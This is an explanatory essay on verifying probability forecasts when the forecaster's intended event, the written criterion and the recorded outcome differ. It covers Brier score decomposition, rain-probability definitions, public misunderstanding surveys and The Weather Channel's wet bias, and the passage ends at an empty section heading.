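# Scoring AI predictions when the predicted event is ambiguously defined

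## How a probability is scored, and the three events involved

A probability forecast gives the chance that some event will happen, such as an 80% chance of rain tomorrow or a 30% chance of a recession next year. Probabilistic weather forecasts go back at least to the eighteenth century, according to *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023). AI weather models and language models now produce probability forecasts too. Evaluators judge a forecaster by collecting many forecasts, looking up what happened in each case and computing a score, a process meteorologists call verification.

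Verifying a forecast depends on matching its probability to the right event. The forecaster may have one event in mind, the written rules may describe another, and the rain gauge, news report or answer key used to score the forecast may record a third. When these events differ, an accurate forecaster can look overconfident or a poor one can look good. Meteorologists have argued over such cases since the 1880s, and people who test AI systems now have the same arguments.

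### Calibration and the reliability diagram

A single outcome can't show whether a probability was right or wrong, unless the probability was 0% or 100%. Events given a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten, so one such failure doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. A large set of forecasts, however, can be checked for calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that events given 70% happen 70% of the time.

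Checking calibration takes more forecasts than one might think. E. C. Capen gave an example for petroleum engineers in a 1976 article, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). A reader assigns a 70% probability to each of 20 statements, and so should get about 14 right. A calibrated reader would get 10 or fewer right only 4.8% of the time, so a result that low is fair evidence of bad calibration, but 12 right would be hardly any evidence.

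A reliability diagram is the usual way to show calibration. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability; *Forecast verification*, an online guide that meteorologists maintain, suggests 0–5%, 5–15%, 15–25% and so on. For each bin, the analyst plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency of the event on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the probabilities were too high, and points above it mean they were too low. An overconfident forecaster produces a line flatter than the diagonal, because events given 5% happen more than 5% of the time and events given 95% happen less than 95% of the time.

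A point on the diagonal shows only that the forecasts in the bin were right on average. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) uses the term "quasi-bucket" for a bin whose events do not all have the same true probability. If half the events in the 30% bin have a true probability of 10% and the other half have a true probability of 50%, the point will still sit on the diagonal.

### The Brier score

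Glenn Brier proposed the most common summary number in 1950. Write f for the stated probability and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happened and y = 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average of (f − y)² over all the forecasts. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better and zero is perfect. A forecaster who says 50% every time gets exactly 0.25 whatever happens, which makes 0.25 a useful figure to remember. (Brier's original version ran from 0 to 2, so older papers can show numbers twice as large.)

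In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score splits into three parts. Group the N forecasts by stated probability. Group k holds n_k forecasts, all with probability f_k, and the event happened in a fraction o_k of them. Over the whole set the event happened in a fraction o. Then

Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k (f_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k (o_k − o)² + o(1 − o).

The term with (f_k − o_k)² measures calibration. It is the average squared distance of the points from the diagonal of the reliability diagram, and it is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The term with (o_k − o)² measures refinement, which is how well the forecaster separates cases where the event is likely from cases where it is not. It has a minus sign because more refinement lowers the score. The remaining term, o(1 − o), is the uncertainty of the event itself, which no forecaster can change. Meteorologists usually call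 refinement "resolution", but forecasting tournaments use that word for deciding whether a question came out yes or no. "Refinement" is therefore less ambiguous, though some authors use it for refinement and uncertainty taken together.

Suppose a commuter forecasts whether her train will be late on 100 mornings. On 50 of them she says 20%, and the train is late on 15, or 30%. On the other 50 she says 80%, and the train is late on 35, or 70%. Each group's frequency differs from her forecast by 0.1, so the calibration term is 0.1² = 0.01. Each group's frequency differs from the overall 50% by 0.2, so the refinement term is 0.2² = 0.04. The uncertainty term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Her Brier score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22. She is somewhat overconfident, but she still beats a colleague who says 50% every morning, who is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25 because the forecasts don't distinguish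 one morning from another.

In general, a forecast is useful when its Brier score is below its uncertainty term, which happens when refinement exceeds the calibration term, according to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013). Analysts often express this comparison as a Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to that of a reference forecast, such as the long-run frequency. The commuter's skill score is 1 − 0.22/0.25, or 12%.

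Because of the uncertainty term, a forecaster who always says 1% for an event that happens 1% of the time gets a score of about 0.01 with no skill. Raw Brier scores for different events are therefore not comparable, and redefining an event changes the score even if the forecaster's knowledge stays the same.

### What makes a scoring rule proper

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects the best score by reporting the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose the forecaster believes that the event has probability q and is thinking of reporting f. With probability q the event happens and the cost is (1 − f)². With probability 1 − q it does not, and the cost is f². The expected score is

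q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q − 2qf + f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q). The penalty (f − q)² is zero only when f equals q, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honestly.

Many natural-looking rules fail this test, including one that uses the distance between f and y instead of its square. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes 60% and reports 60% expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, but reporting 100% lowers it to 0.40. Anyone whose belief is not exactly 50% does best by reporting 0% or 100%, whichever is closer to that belief.

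Informal evaluation can be even worse. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975), a guide to getting probabilities from experts, treats such incentives as a source of bias. The example in the version that Howard and Matheson reprinted is a sales manager who deliberately forecasts low, expecting to look good when sales come in higher.

Meteorologists connect proper scoring with what Murphy in 1993 called consistency, meaning that a forecast should match the forecaster's true belief about the future weather. Wilson's survey *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* defines strictly proper scores as those that encourage consistent forecasts. In the derivation, however, the guarantee applies to q, the forecaster's probability for whatever event sets y to 1, which may not be the event the forecaster was talking about.

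### Claimed, defined and recorded events

Maria tells her colleagues that there is a 30% chance her train will be late tomorrow. She means more than ten minutes late, which would make her miss the nine o'clock meeting. The office runs a forecasting game, and its written rule counts a train as late if it arrives at least one minute after its scheduled time. The person who runs the game settles each forecast by checking the rail operator's log. The next morning the train arrives four minutes after its scheduled time. The log, which takes its times from a signal some way outside the station, shows the train as on time.

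The claimed event is what the forecaster meant to predict, here a delay of more than ten minutes, which did not happen. The defined event is what the written scoring criterion describes, here a delay of one minute or more, which did happen. The recorded event is what appears in the chosen source, here a log with no delay in it. Any difference among the three is an event mismatch. Maria's score that morning is the same as if the office had scored her on what she meant, but only because two mismatches happened to cancel.

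Mismatches come from different faults, and it pays to keep them apart.

A criterion is vague if informed readers can apply it to the same facts and get different results. If the office rule had said only that the train must be "late", one colleague might have counted four minutes as late and another might not. They would agree on when the train arrived but disagree about who won, and no further evidence about the train would settle it. Wilson points out that a forecast of a "chance of rain" can't be verified until somebody defines "chance", and that a precipitation forecast should also state its period and whether it applies to a point or an area. Wilson wants all this written down in advance so that nobody can reinterpret the forecast afterwards.

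A clear criterion can also describe a different event from the one the forecaster meant. The one-minute rule, for example, is unambiguous but does not measure what Maria was forecasting. Correcting such a mismatch by adjusting the criterion to fit the forecast is risky if done after the fact. Wilson considers a similar step, processing the observations to match the forecast better, and generally advises against it because it can bias the results in favour of the forecasts being tested.

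Finally, the criterion and the forecaster may agree on the event, but the source may misreport it. Capen found such an error in a quiz that members of the Society of Petroleum Engineers took to test their judgment of uncertainty. The answers came from an almanac, which gave the number of automobiles for one question as 12.8 million. After the testing, Capen checked other sources and concluded that this figure included all motor vehicles and that there were only 10.3 million automobiles. The correction barely changed the results, because most people who missed that question had missed it by a wide margin.

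### The cost of being scored on a different event

The identity behind proper scoring also gives the price of a mismatch between claimed and defined event. Call the claimed event A and the defined event B. The forecaster honestly reports p for A, and p is correct. The scorer uses B, whose probability is q. Putting p in place of f gives

expected Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Suppose the chance of a delay over ten minutes (A, the event Maria meant) is 30%, as she says, and the chance of a delay of at least a minute (B, the event the office scores) is 60%. Under the office rule, her score is 0.49 with probability 0.6 and 0.09 with probability 0.4, so her expected score is 0.33. If she were scored on A, it would be 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Only 0.03 of the extra 0.12 arises because B is harder to predict than A. The other 0.09 is the penalty (p − q)² for misjudging the chance of B, which she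 was not forecasting. Her 0.33 is also worse than the 0.25 that a colleague gets by saying 50% every day. On a reliability diagram, she looks badly calibrated because her 30% forecasts come true 60% of the time.

The ranking of two forecasters can also reverse. Suppose Tom also has delays of more than ten minutes in mind but thinks they are twice as likely as they are, and says 60%. His expected score on A is 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30, which is worse than Maria's. His expected score on B is 0.24, which is better than hers, because his error about trains happens to equal the difference in probability between A and B.

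A mismatch does not always worsen the expected score. If the office counted only delays of an hour or more, with a probability of 5%, Maria's 30% would have an expected score of 0.0475 + 0.0625 = 0.11. That is about half her expected score on the event she meant, because the first term, which reflects the event's own uncertainty, is small for a rare event. If B has the same probability as A on every forecast, her expected score does not change, even if the two events happen on different days. A good score therefore does not prove that the scorer and the forecaster had the same event in mind.

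Anyone who reads the office rule carefully will see that the best report is 60%. The Brier score remains proper, so forecasters still get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, but the beliefs being scored are about B. If Maria keeps answering the question as she understood it, her score is worse by 0.09 per forecast on average. If she forecasts the rule instead, her score improves, but a colleague who wants to know whether to move the meeting hears 60% when the useful answer was 30%.

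### The cost of a faulty record

Now let everyone agree on the event and let the record contain errors. Suppose the source records a non-event as an event at rate a, and misses a real event at rate b, and suppose both rates are the same whatever the forecast was. Take all the cases to which a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives probability p. The event really happens in a fraction p of them, and the record picks up a fraction 1 − b of those. In the remaining 1 − p nothing happens, but the record shows an event in a fraction a of them. The observed frequency is

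(1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p.

This is a straight line with slope 1 − a − b, so errors of either kind flatten the reliability diagram. The table gives the frequency the analyst will see for a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

| Stated probability | Both error rates 5% | Misses 10% of events, no false events | False events in 10% of non-events, no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5% | 14.5% |
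| 20% | 23% | 18% | 28% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% | 55% |
| 80% | 77% | 72% | 82% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 95.5% |

If the record misses 5% of the events that happen and wrongly includes 5% of those that don't, events forecast at 95% are recorded as happening 90.5% of the time, and events forecast at 5% are recorded as happening 9.5% of the time. This looks like typical overconfidence, but it comes entirely from errors in the record. The forecaster's probabilities seem too high throughout if the only errors are missed events, and too low if the only errors are false entries.

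Recording errors hurt confident forecasters the most. If events with a 99% chance are recorded with both error rates at 5%, their observed frequency is 94.1%, so a forecaster who correctly said 99% seems to be wrong almost six times as often as the forecast implies. Recording errors also distort the frequency of rare events. If an event has a 1% chance, and the record misses 5% of the times it happens and falsely reports it 1% of the times it doesn't, it will be recorded 1.94% of the time, and slightly more than half of those records will be false.

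*Forecast verification* says that many verifiers ignore errors in the observations, and that they can safely do so if those errors are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts. Ignoring them worked in Capen's quiz. But this becomes harder to justify as forecasters improve, because observations accurate enough to expose bad forecasts may not be accurate enough to grade good ones.

The incentive is the same as with a mismatched criterion. When the true chance is 95% and both error rates are 5%, the record will show the event with probability 0.905, so a forecaster scored against the record with a proper rule gets the best expected score by reporting 0.905. Reporting that number instead of an honest 95% improves the expected score only slightly, from 0.0880 to 0.0860. The errors in the record have a much larger effect, raising the honest forecaster's expected score from 0.0475 against the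 truth to 0.0880, and most of that increase is noise that no choice of forecast removes.

If the error rates a and b are known, the scorer can correct for them. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that Christopher Ferro introduced in 2017. The scorer starts with the ordinary Brier score, then adds a(2f − 1)/(1 − a − b) if the record shows no event, or subtracts b(2f − 1)/(1 − a − b) if it shows one. For a forecast of 95% with both error rates at 5%, the adjustment is 0.05 either way, so a recorded event scores −0.0475 and a recorded non-event scores 0.9525. The forecaster expects the record to show an event 90.5% of the time, which gives an average score of 0.0475, the same as if the record had no errors. Individual scores can be negative and mean little, but the average is right, so forecasters again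 do best by reporting their true probability for the real event.

The correction requires knowing a and b, which usually means having a better record to compare with, at least for a sample. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) extends Ferro's approach to whole distributions of scores, but only for idealised cases in which the parameters are known. Another difficulty is that the error rates may depend on the forecast, for instance if observers look harder for damage after a warning. Wessel and colleagues allow for this by estimating the rates separately for each band of forecast probability. The corrected score is then still right on average, but it is no longer proper. They also treat the result as unreliable when 1 − a − b falls below 0.05, where the record is almost unrelated to the event.

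### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts interview experts about uncertain quantities, and an expert cannot give a sensible probability for a quantity that isn't clearly defined. To check the definition, Spetzler and Staël von Holstein tell the interviewer to imagine a clairvoyant and ask whether that person could give the quantity's value as a single number without asking for clarification. Their example, in the text that Howard and Matheson reprinted, is the price of wheat in a given year. The clairvoyant would have to ask what kind of wheat, how much of it, on what date, at which exchange, and whether to give the buying or selling price. The closing price of durum wheat on June 30, 1975 at the Chicago Commodity Exchange passes the check.

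Howard (1988), in *Decision Analysis*, gave the clairvoyant access to all future newspapers and all readings of physical devices. In later teaching he added that the clairvoyant has perfect knowledge of the facts but no judgment. This matters because a clairvoyant with judgment could decide that four minutes is not really "late", and the vagueness would go unnoticed.

On its own, the test detects only vague criteria. "The train arrives at least one minute after the timetabled time" passes, although it is the wrong event for Maria's forecast. To find that fault, someone has to ask the clairvoyant two questions, one in the forecaster's words and one in the words of the rule, and look for a day on which the answers would differ, such as a day when the train is four minutes late. The test also doesn't detect an error in the operator's log, because the clairvoyant knows when the train arrived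 without consulting it.

Rule-writers sometimes try to avoid problems with the record by writing the source into the criterion, so that a train counts as late if the operator's log shows it as late. This criterion also passes the test, and the record can't contradict it, because the record now defines it. But the log can still be wrong about the train, and a forecaster who predicted whether the train would be late is now scored on whether the log shows it as late, which is a different event.

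## A 30% chance of rain: at one point or somewhere in the area

The chance of rain in a US forecast has a written definition precise enough for Howard's clairvoyant to apply, but many readers and some forecasters have a different event in mind. Much of the confusion is about whether a 30% chance of rain means rain at one address or rain somewhere in the county, which are different forecasts.

### The official definition

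Forecasters call the number the probability of precipitation, or PoP. The National Weather Service's *Product Guide* defines it as the likelihood that a measurable amount of precipitation will fall at any given point in the forecast area during a specified period.

A measurable amount is at least 0.01 inch (0.25 mm) of water, with any snow or ice melted first. Anything less is a "trace" and doesn't count, so a day can be officially dry even if drizzle wets the pavement.

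The forecast has to make clear what period it covers. In an example in the National Weather Service handout *Precipitation Probability*, "this afternoon" means noon to 6 p.m. *What Does the "Probability of Precipitation" Mean?* (Schaefer and Livingston, 1988) quotes the service's operations manual, which calls a probability of precipitation with no clear period "meaningless".

The point can be any spot in the forecast area, such as the reader's house. A probability of precipitation given for a whole county applies at every point in the county, according to the American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *probability of precipitation (POP)*. The society warns against confusing this with the probability of rain somewhere in the area.

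Canada uses the same three parts with slightly different values. The Government of Canada's *Guide to public weather forecasts* sets the threshold at 0.2 mm of rain or 0.2 cm of snow, at "any random point of the forecast region". A shower that leaves 0.22 mm in the gauge therefore counts as rain in Canada but as a trace in the United States. Canadian forecasts also state the chance only as 30%, 40%, 60% or 70%. A forecaster who believes the chance is 50% has to say 40% or 60%, which adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score.

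The Canadian phrase "random point" makes clear that the forecast is for a place picked at random, whereas the American "any given point" could also mean each place in the area. The two readings differ when the chance of rain varies within the forecast area, for instance because part of it is mountainous. Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, explain that the official US number is an average of the point probabilities, and that forecasters generally assume the chance is the same everywhere. Schaefer and Livingston give the example of three places with chances of 10%, 30% and 50%. The PoP is 30%, which is correct for a place picked at random but wrong for two of the three places. If the official rain gauge is at the place with a 50% chance, a forecaster who correctly says 30% will see rain recorded half the time.

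### Whether people misunderstand the event or the number

By the late 1970s some meteorologists wanted to drop the percentages from public forecasts, because surveys had found that many people couldn't explain them. Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) pointed out in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* that these surveys had asked which event the forecast was about, without testing whether people understood the probability. They also knew of no study that had checked whether people understood forecasts without numbers any better.

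Seventy-nine people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students, answered a multiple-choice question about what a precipitation probability of 30% means. They were recruited through an advertisement in the University of Oregon's campus newspaper. Only 39% chose the official meaning, a 30% chance of measurable precipitation at any one point, while 56% chose a 30% chance of precipitation somewhere in the forecast area. The other four people chose one of the remaining options, which were rain for 30% of the time and rain over 30% of the area if it rained at all.

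Another question replaced the number with the words "precipitation is likely today". The point reading was chosen by 28%, down from 39%, and the area reading by 44%. The drop was not statistically significant, so the result doesn't show that words are worse than numbers, but it doesn't suggest they are better either. Only 14 people chose the point reading in both questions.

Respondents did much better on the questions about the probability itself. Asked about an 80% forecast, 90% of them picked the right answer, though on about half the questionnaires that answer, "There is an 80% chance of precipitation", only repeated the forecast. On the rest, the right answer was a 20% chance of no precipitation, and 87% still chose it. On a harder question about a 20% forecast, 65% correctly chose odds of 8 to 2 against precipitation. Another 21% chose rain on "exactly" 2 of 10 similar occasions, which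 is wrong only because of the word "exactly".

Murphy and colleagues concluded that the main problem was confusion about the event. Their respondents understood the percentage but often misidentified the event it referred to, and they also misidentified the event when a forecast had no percentage. Removing the percentages would therefore lose information without correcting the misunderstanding. The researchers recommended keeping the percentages and teaching the public what event they refer to.

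The sample was small, and the researchers did not consider it representative. In trials of an earlier questionnaire with 236 people in four other towns, 51% chose a point reading and 43% an area reading. So it is uncertain which reading was more common, though both were clearly widespread. The researchers also couldn't tell whether people failed to see the difference between a point and an area or didn't know which one the Weather Service meant. Not knowing would be understandable, since the Weather Service seldom specified this in its forecasts.

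### Forecasters disagree too

Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Probability Forecasts*, surveyed National Weather Service forecasters and received replies from 689. Asked which definition of probability of precipitation (PoP) they preferred, 40.1% chose the official one, 35.6% chose the probability of rain somewhere in the area, and 14.5% chose the fraction of the area they expected to get wet, as Winkler and Murphy later reported. Some also said they used unofficial definitions when preparing forecasts, so a member of the public who took 30% to mean rain somewhere in the area may sometimes have understood the forecast as the forecaster intended.

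Disagreement over what "probability of precipitation" (PoP) means has lasted. In *Through the Eyes of the Experts*, Stewart, Williams and colleagues (2016) surveyed 188 meteorologists and broadcasters, who gave a variety of definitions and were highly confident in them. Only 8% thought the profession used the term consistently, while 43% saw little or no consistency. On average, they guessed that 22% of the public understood it accurately.

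The event a scorer must check can therefore vary between forecasters, even when they work in the same office and use the same manual.

### Later surveys of the public

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, put a similar question to 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. The options were rain for 30% of the time, in 30% of the region, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the last, which the researchers took as correct. Only a fifth to a third did in the European cities, where the most common answer was rain for 30% of the time.

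The researchers agreed with Murphy and colleagues that people understood the percentage, but they explained the confusion differently. They thought a probability for a single day leaves people guessing what it is 30% of, and that forecasters should explain that it rains on 3 of every 10 occasions when they make this forecast.

That advice helps with the time reading but not with the Eugene problem, because "rain on 30% of days like tomorrow" doesn't specify where the rain falls. Someone who thinks it will rain somewhere in New York on 30% of such days would choose the same answer as someone thinking of one street corner. The New York result therefore can't be used to tell whether people had become better at distinguishing a point from an area.

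The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) summarises three experiments that Susan Joslyn, a psychologist there, and her colleagues ran with more than 450 students. In the first, students saw a forecast with a chance of rain and had to say how much of the time it would rain and over how much of the area. The right answer to both questions was "can't tell from this forecast", and 43% of students gave it both times. In the third experiment 52% did, and students were less likely to make errors when the forecast also stated the chance of no rain.

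Part of the apparent confusion comes from the questionnaires. *Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018) found that people rated the days answer as harder to understand and imagine than the wrong answers. When the researchers replaced it with an answer about the share of computer forecasts that contain rain, 59% of 114 Americans chose the new answer. Among those who didn't write their own answer, the figure was 67%, compared with 53% in an earlier survey that used the days wording. The article also cites a 2008 survey by Morss and colleagues in which people answered the question twice, with different wording. The correct shares were 29% and 19%, and only 7% of people were right both times, so small differences between surveys mean little.

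But the new wording also leaves out where the rain falls. The article describes PoP as the share of simulations with at least 1 mm of precipitation "anywhere in the forecasted area", which is the area reading.

Others have made the same mistake while correcting the public. A Live Science story on Joslyn's work, *Rainy Weather Forecasts Misunderstood by Many*, said that a 20% chance of rain means an 80% chance of no rain anywhere in the forecast area. Gigerenzer and colleagues quote the website of Sirmione, an Italian lakeside town, which ruled out the time and region readings of a 70% forecast and then told readers that "somewhere in this region there are 7 out of 10 chances of rain".

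### Ten districts

The two readings can give very different probabilities. The table shows days in a hypothetical forecast area of ten equal districts, where rain in a district wets all of it. The average point probability is 30% on each day, so the official forecast is the same.

| Expected weather | Average point probability | Probability of rain somewhere | Average share of districts wet if it rains |
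|---|---|---|---|
| A shower is certain to cross exactly three districts | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| A 60% chance of a shower that crosses exactly five districts | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| A 30% chance of rain that covers all ten districts | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| Each district has its own independent 30% chance | 30% | 97% | 31% |

On the first day, rain is certain somewhere in the area, but a resident who doesn't know the shower's path has a 30% chance of rain at home. On the third day, it rains on everyone or no one, so the two probabilities are equal. In the last row, the chance that all ten districts stay dry is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%, so the chance of rain somewhere in the area is about 97%.

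The area probability can't be lower than the highest point probability, because rain at any point is also rain in the area. It also can't exceed the sum of the point probabilities. For ten districts at 30% each, the area probability could be anything from 30% to 100%. There is no fixed conversion between point and area probabilities because the relationship depends on how the rain is spread.

### Confidence times area covered

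Many explanations of PoP seem to connect the two readings with a formula that multiplies the forecaster's confidence by the share of the area that will get rain. In the National Weather Service handout's examples, a forecaster who is 80% certain that rain will develop and expects it to cover 50% of the area gets a PoP of 40%. So does one who is 40% certain that rain will arrive and expects it to cover the whole area.

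The formula is correct if its two terms have the right meanings. Let *a* be the probability of rain somewhere in the area, and let *c* be the average share of the area that gets wet when there is any rain. With probability *a* the average coverage is *c*, and otherwise it is zero, so

expected coverage = a × c + (1 − a) × 0 = a × c.

The expected coverage also equals the average point probability. In the ten-district example, each district adds one tenth to the coverage if it gets rain, so it adds one tenth of its chance of rain to the expected coverage. The ten contributions add up to the average chance. Therefore PoP = a × c, as Schaefer and Livingston show, and each row of the table satisfies the formula. PoP is the chance at a particular address only if the chance is the same everywhere.

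If PoP equals the expected coverage, then "30% of the area will get rain" is true as an average over many 30% forecasts. Schaefer and Livingston anticipated that their colleagues would object, but insisted that the statement was correct, with the stress on "expected". It is still wrong as a statement about tomorrow. In the third row of the table, for example, the coverage is either zero or 100%.

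Most of the confusion comes from the word "confidence". In *Problematic Perceptions of Probability of Precipitation*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, a forecaster is 80% confident that half of Cleveland will get rain, and the PoP is given as 40%. But the 80% is confidence in a particular coverage, so the other 20% can include rain over a different share of the city. The PoP is 40% only if the alternative is no rain. If the alternative is rain over all of Cleveland, the PoP is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%.

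Two forecasts can give the same result in the formula but different chances of precipitation somewhere in the area. The McGill article points out that 90% confidence with 50% coverage gives the same 45% as 50% confidence with 90% coverage, and concludes that such combinations mean similar things. That is true for someone who stays in one place, but a road department that must send out a crew if snow falls anywhere in the city has a 90% chance of needing one in the first case and 50% in the second.

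Readers also can't work backwards from the published number to the two factors. RopeWiki's *Probability of Precipitation*, a page on a hobbyists' wiki, points out that the Weather Service doesn't release them, and adds that forecasters don't consistently use the formula today. The words used in forecasts are little help. The National Weather Service office in Birmingham, Alabama, lists terms for uncertainty and terms for coverage beside the same percentages, and at 10% it uses "isolated" for both.

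### Scoring point forecasts on the area event

Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives the probability of rain at a point, but the scorer records rain if it fell anywhere in the area. Suppose also that whenever it rains, half the area gets wet, so the area probability is twice the point probability. It then rains somewhere in the area after 20% of the 10% forecasts, 60% of the 30% forecasts and all of the 50% forecasts. On the reliability diagram, the points lie on a line twice as steep as the diagonal, and the forecaster seems to give probabilities that are far too low. The 30% forecasts get the same expected Brier score as Maria's did under the office rule.

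The opposite error puts the points below the diagonal. If the forecaster means rain somewhere in the area and the scorer checks a single gauge, the gauge records rain 30% of the time when the forecast is 60%, and the forecaster seems to exaggerate the risk of rain.

In Winkler and Murphy's study, fourteen forecasters at the Weather Service's St. Louis office gave several kinds of probability for the same periods from November 1972 to March 1973, including point and area probabilities of rain. A network of 20 rain gauges defined the area. The average gauge recorded rain in 22.7% of the periods, and the forecasters' average point probability was within 0.2 percentage points of that. At least one gauge recorded rain in 33.2% of the periods, but the forecasters' area probabilities averaged only 24.0%. On the reliability diagram, the area curve lay above the diagonal and was generally much further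 from it than the point curves were.

The forecasters had written definitions of both events on their response sheets, yet in 89% of the 771 sets of forecasts the area probability was the same as the highest point probability. In another 8% it was lower, so the two could not both be right. The forecasters had in effect repeated their usual point forecast as the area forecast, so the area curve shows roughly what happens when someone scores point forecasts on the area event. It's impossible to tell from the diagram alone whether they misjudged the area event or were still thinking about a point.

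The gap in St. Louis was fairly small because winter rain there tended to be widespread. When any gauge had rain, on average 68% of them did (22.7% divided by 33.2%). With scattered summer showers, that share would be lower and the area curve would be further from the diagonal.

Replacing the forecasts with the frequencies on the diagram corrects the mismatch only if the rain is always spread in the same way. Suppose half of the 30% forecasts are for days when a shower is certain to cross three of the ten districts, and half are for days with a 30% chance of rain in all ten and a 70% chance of rain in none. It will rain somewhere on 65% of these days. Changing every 30% to 65% puts the point on the diagonal and lowers the expected Brier score from 0.35 to about 0.23, but a forecaster who said 100% on the shower days and 30% on the others would have an expected score of 0.105.

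## The Weather Channel's rain forecasts: which hours the number covers

A chance of rain depends on the period as well as the place. The Weather Channel, a US cable network, published a daytime chance of rain on its website for the current day and each of the next nine. Its forecasts became the best-known case of "wet bias", forecasting rain more often than it falls. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, found that when the site gave a 20% chance for the same day, rain followed only 5.5% of the time.

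But the number on the site was the highest of the hourly chances of rain, not the chance of rain during the day, and the researchers scored it against rain at any time between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. The 5.5% could therefore mean that the company exaggerated the risk of rain, or that the researchers scored it on an event it had not forecast.

### Matching the forecasts to rain gauges

Bickel and Kim, then engineers at Texas A&M University, collected 169,163 forecasts over the 14 months from November 2004 to January 2006. The Weather Channel didn't archive its forecasts, so Bickel and Kim copied them from its website every day at 11:30 a.m. Central time. They began with one city in each of the 50 states.

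Bickel and Kim had planned to use The Weather Channel's own rainfall records, but these were daily totals, while the forecasts covered only 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. local time. Rain at midnight would have counted as a success for a daytime rain forecast. They switched to hourly records from the federal National Climatic Data Center, using the station nearest to each forecast location. Eight of these stations were more than 20 km away, including the one for Valdez, Alaska, which was 72 km away and differed in elevation by more than 1,500 metres. They dropped all eight locations, and the gauges for the remaining 42 were about 7 km away on average.

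The hourly records stay on standard time all year, but the forecasts followed local clocks. In summer the researchers therefore counted rain from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. standard time, except in Arizona and Hawaii, where the clocks don't change. Without this correction they would have missed rain in the first hour of the forecast and counted rain in the hour after it ended. They treated anything under 0.01 inch as no rain.

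For same-day forecasts, Bickel and Kim counted only rain that fell after the forecast time, because part of the day was already over when the forecast appeared. In the Eastern time zone, this left eight of the original twelve hours, from 11 a.m. to 7 p.m.

The site gave a same-day chance of 20% on 4,930 occasions. If those forecasts had been calibrated, it would have rained on about 986 of them, but it rained on about 270, or 5.5%. For calibrated, independent forecasts, the observed frequency would fall 99% of the time between 18.5% and 21.5%. These forecasts weren't independent, since one storm can wet several cities, but 5.5% would fall within the 99% range only if all 4,930 carried no more information than about 50 independent ones.

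The forecasts exaggerated the chance of rain only at low probabilities. Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated. The average same-day forecast was 5.2 percentage points higher than the frequency of rain, and the 20% forecasts alone accounted for about 4.1 of those points.

Changing every same-day 20% forecast to 5.5% would have lowered the Brier score only slightly, from 0.095 to 0.089, and raised the skill score from 36% to 40%. A user who knew that "20%" meant about 5% would have lost no information.

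### The highest hour and the whole day

Bruce Rose, a meteorologist and software designer at The Weather Channel, explained the company's procedure to Bickel and Kim. Its system estimated a chance of rain for each hour, and the 12-hour figure was the highest of these, after rounding and some adjustment to match the description of the weather.

Suppose the chance of rain is 20% in each of the twelve hours, so the published figure is also 20%. The chance of rain at some time in the twelve hours depends on how rain in one hour is related to rain in the others. If the twelve hours divide into n independent periods, each either wet throughout or dry throughout, the chance of rain at some time is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

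| How the hours are connected | Published figure | Chance of rain in the 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Rain in all twelve hours or in none | 20% | 20% |
| Two independent six-hour spells | 20% | 36% |
| Four independent three-hour spells | 20% | 59% |
| Twelve independent hours | 20% | 93% |

As with the ten districts, the chance of rain at some point in the whole period is at least as high as the chance in the hour when rain is most likely, and usually higher.

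Peter Neilley, then head of forecasting at The Weather Company, which supplied the channel's forecasts, gave similar examples from real weather in Inside Science's *How Do Daily Weather Forecasts Relate To Hourly Forecasts?* (2014). If a hurricane has a one-in-five chance of hitting Florida and would bring rain from dawn to dusk, the hourly and daily chances of rain are almost the same. Thunderstorms may have a 10–15% chance in any hour but a much larger chance over the day. Neilley said that hours tend to be more independent in summer and more closely connected in winter.

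The Weather Company's *Limited Availability* (2015), a manual for users of its data, still defines the daytime figure as the "maximum probability of precipitation". Other providers define their figures differently. WeatherBug, for example, describes its daily figure as the confidence that measurable rain or snow will fall at any time during the day.

A blogger at Econlib (2014) found a forecast for Oakton, Virginia, that gave a 60% chance of rain for the day, but 70% for the hour at 7 p.m. and 60% for several other evening hours. The maximum rule would explain the repeated 60%, and the 70% may have been left out because the daytime period ended at 7 p.m. Readers suggested instead that the site updated its hourly figures more often than its daily ones.

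### The mismatch works in the wrong direction

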